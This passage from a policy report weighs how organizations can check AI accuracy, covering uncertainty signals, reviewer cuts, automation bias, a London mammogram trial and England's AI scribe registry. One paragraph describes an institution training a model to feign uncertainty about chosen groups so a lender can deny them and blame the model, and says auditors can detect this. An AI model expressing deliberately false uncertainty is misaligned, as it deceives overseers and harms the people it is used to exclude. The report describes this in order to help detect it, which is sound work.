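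The incentive to use uncertainty signals may weaken as models improve. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic theory paper, shows that calibration is worth less when a model is more reliable, since users have fewer bad outputs to avoid. Giving calibration less weight is reasonable if errors do little harm. But a hospital may still want uncertainty signals from a model that is right 99% of the time if a single wrong drug dose can kill someone.

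A vendor or deploying organization can also fake a model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that an institution could train a model to seem uncertain about chosen groups of people. A lender could then turn those people away and blame the model's uncertainty. An outside auditor whose test cases include those people can detect this, because the model is right more often than its stated confidence implies.

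Even a good signal is useless without reviewers, and managers may see cutting reviewers as an easy way to save money. If the benefits agency halved its review team and the remaining staff checked 1,000 of the 2,000 doubtful outputs at random, 580 errors would remain. No vendor can prevent that, but the agency could hold every doubtful output until someone had reviewed it, so that cutting staff would create a visible backlog. The backlog would also harm applicants by making them wait longer. Automation does not always lead to less checking. Measure told Nextgov in *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) that the bureau's staff used the time they saved to contact companies and review codes.

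Finally, people may trust an output because it comes with a high score. Radiologists in the German study spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. Some of that difference makes sense because normal exams are probably easier, but an exam wrongly tagged "normal" would also get less attention. The system's alert for suspicious exams avoids this problem by appearing only after the radiologist makes a first judgment. Radiologists who accepted those alerts found 204 cancers. An office could likewise have reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's answer or its confidence.

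Managers can make the same mistake with a whole system, for example by citing its average confidence as proof that it works. Publishing the error rate from the random check alongside that average would make the claim easier to challenge.

### Remedies outside the model

An organization can also get help from other buyers, assessors or regulators. These remedies differ in cost and in who has to provide the expertise.

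| Remedy | Main cost | Who supplies the expertise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score for accuracy | Little, once a test exists | Whoever designs and marks the test | Proposal |
| Shared testing center | Staff and test cases, divided among members | The center | Proposal; England plans a center to share experience with AI scribes |
| Certification of accuracy | Assessor's fees, which vendors may pass on | The assessor | Proposal; existing certificates mostly cover data security |
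| Live trial on local cases | Staff time and technical setup at each site | Local staff, often with the vendor | A trial in London found a badly set threshold |
| England's registry of AI scribes | Suppliers gather evidence and local bodies check it | Mostly local health organizations | In use, but without a central accuracy test |

For a buyer that already runs a test, the easiest change is to require a minimum score. Approved AI scribe vendors in Ontario averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy, so a vendor with the average score would have failed if Ontario had required at least 15. But the test used only two recordings, and a minimum score would not make it more reliable.

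Shared testing is the best way for small organizations to reduce the time each spends on testing. A test of 300 cases at twenty minutes each takes 100 hours, or two hours per clinic if 50 clinics divide the work. Each clinic would still need to test the product locally, because a system that works well across the 50 clinics overall can fail at one of them.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports two evaluations of Google's mammogram system. In the first, which used past exams from about 116,000 women, the AI flagged 6.5% of them for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. In the second, the system ran live at 12 London screening sites, but its results did not affect anyone's care. At one of the two services involved, it flagged 12.3% of women, nearly twice its rate on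 the past exams, while the first human reader flagged 5.3%.

The system could still tell cancers from healthy exams about as well as before, but its threshold was wrong because the researchers had set it using mammograms from 2016, and the trial took place in 2023. They changed the threshold after about two weeks, but the system still flagged 10% of women at that service, roughly twice the human rate. If the service had relied on the earlier test of 116,000 women, it would have discovered the problem on real patients. The trial covered 9,266 exams and needed specialist staff, so few small organizations could run one like it alone.

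England gives local organizations much of the responsibility for checking AI scribes, which it calls ambient voice technology. To join its national registry, suppliers must submit evidence that they meet certain standards, including evidence of benefits in the kind of NHS setting where they want to sell (NHS England, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*). The registry had 19 suppliers in January 2026 (HTN, *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry*, 2026) and 30 by October 8 (NHS England, *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*).

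In version 3 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, published on July 29, 2026, NHS England says it makes only "preliminary completion checks" on what suppliers submit, so a place on the registry is not an endorsement. Local organizations must judge the evidence, audit notes while the product is in use, gather monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and check that the product works for people with different accents. They can run pilots of up to four months. An organization without the tools or skills to meet the clinical safety standards can ask its regional health board for help.

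One outside check, medical device regulation, now covers fewer AI scribes. The registry's original notice required all suppliers to have class 1 medical device accreditation. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the UK's medicines and devices regulator, says that some scribes no longer count as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Products that support diagnosis or treatment remain regulated. The exemption relies on the clinician's review, as Ontario's minister did, although the letter warns of automation bias.

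The letter also tells health organizations to secure contract rights to monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the supplier updates its AI model. These rights go further than Ontario's original arrangements, although the letter does not ask for confidence scores. Ontario at least gave every supplier the same accuracy test, whereas an English clinic has to compare 30 suppliers using evidence that each supplier chose.

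In *Welcoming the AVT Self-Certification Registry*, Sharma, who works for the registered supplier Tandem, calls for clear benchmarks for accuracy and quality of care, partly to give vendors an incentive to improve. NHS England's planned center of excellence could develop them with the hospitals that already use scribes, but its stated aims are to collect lessons, improve the evidence and spread what works. Until someone runs a common test, each organization will have to find out for itself how often its scribe is wrong.
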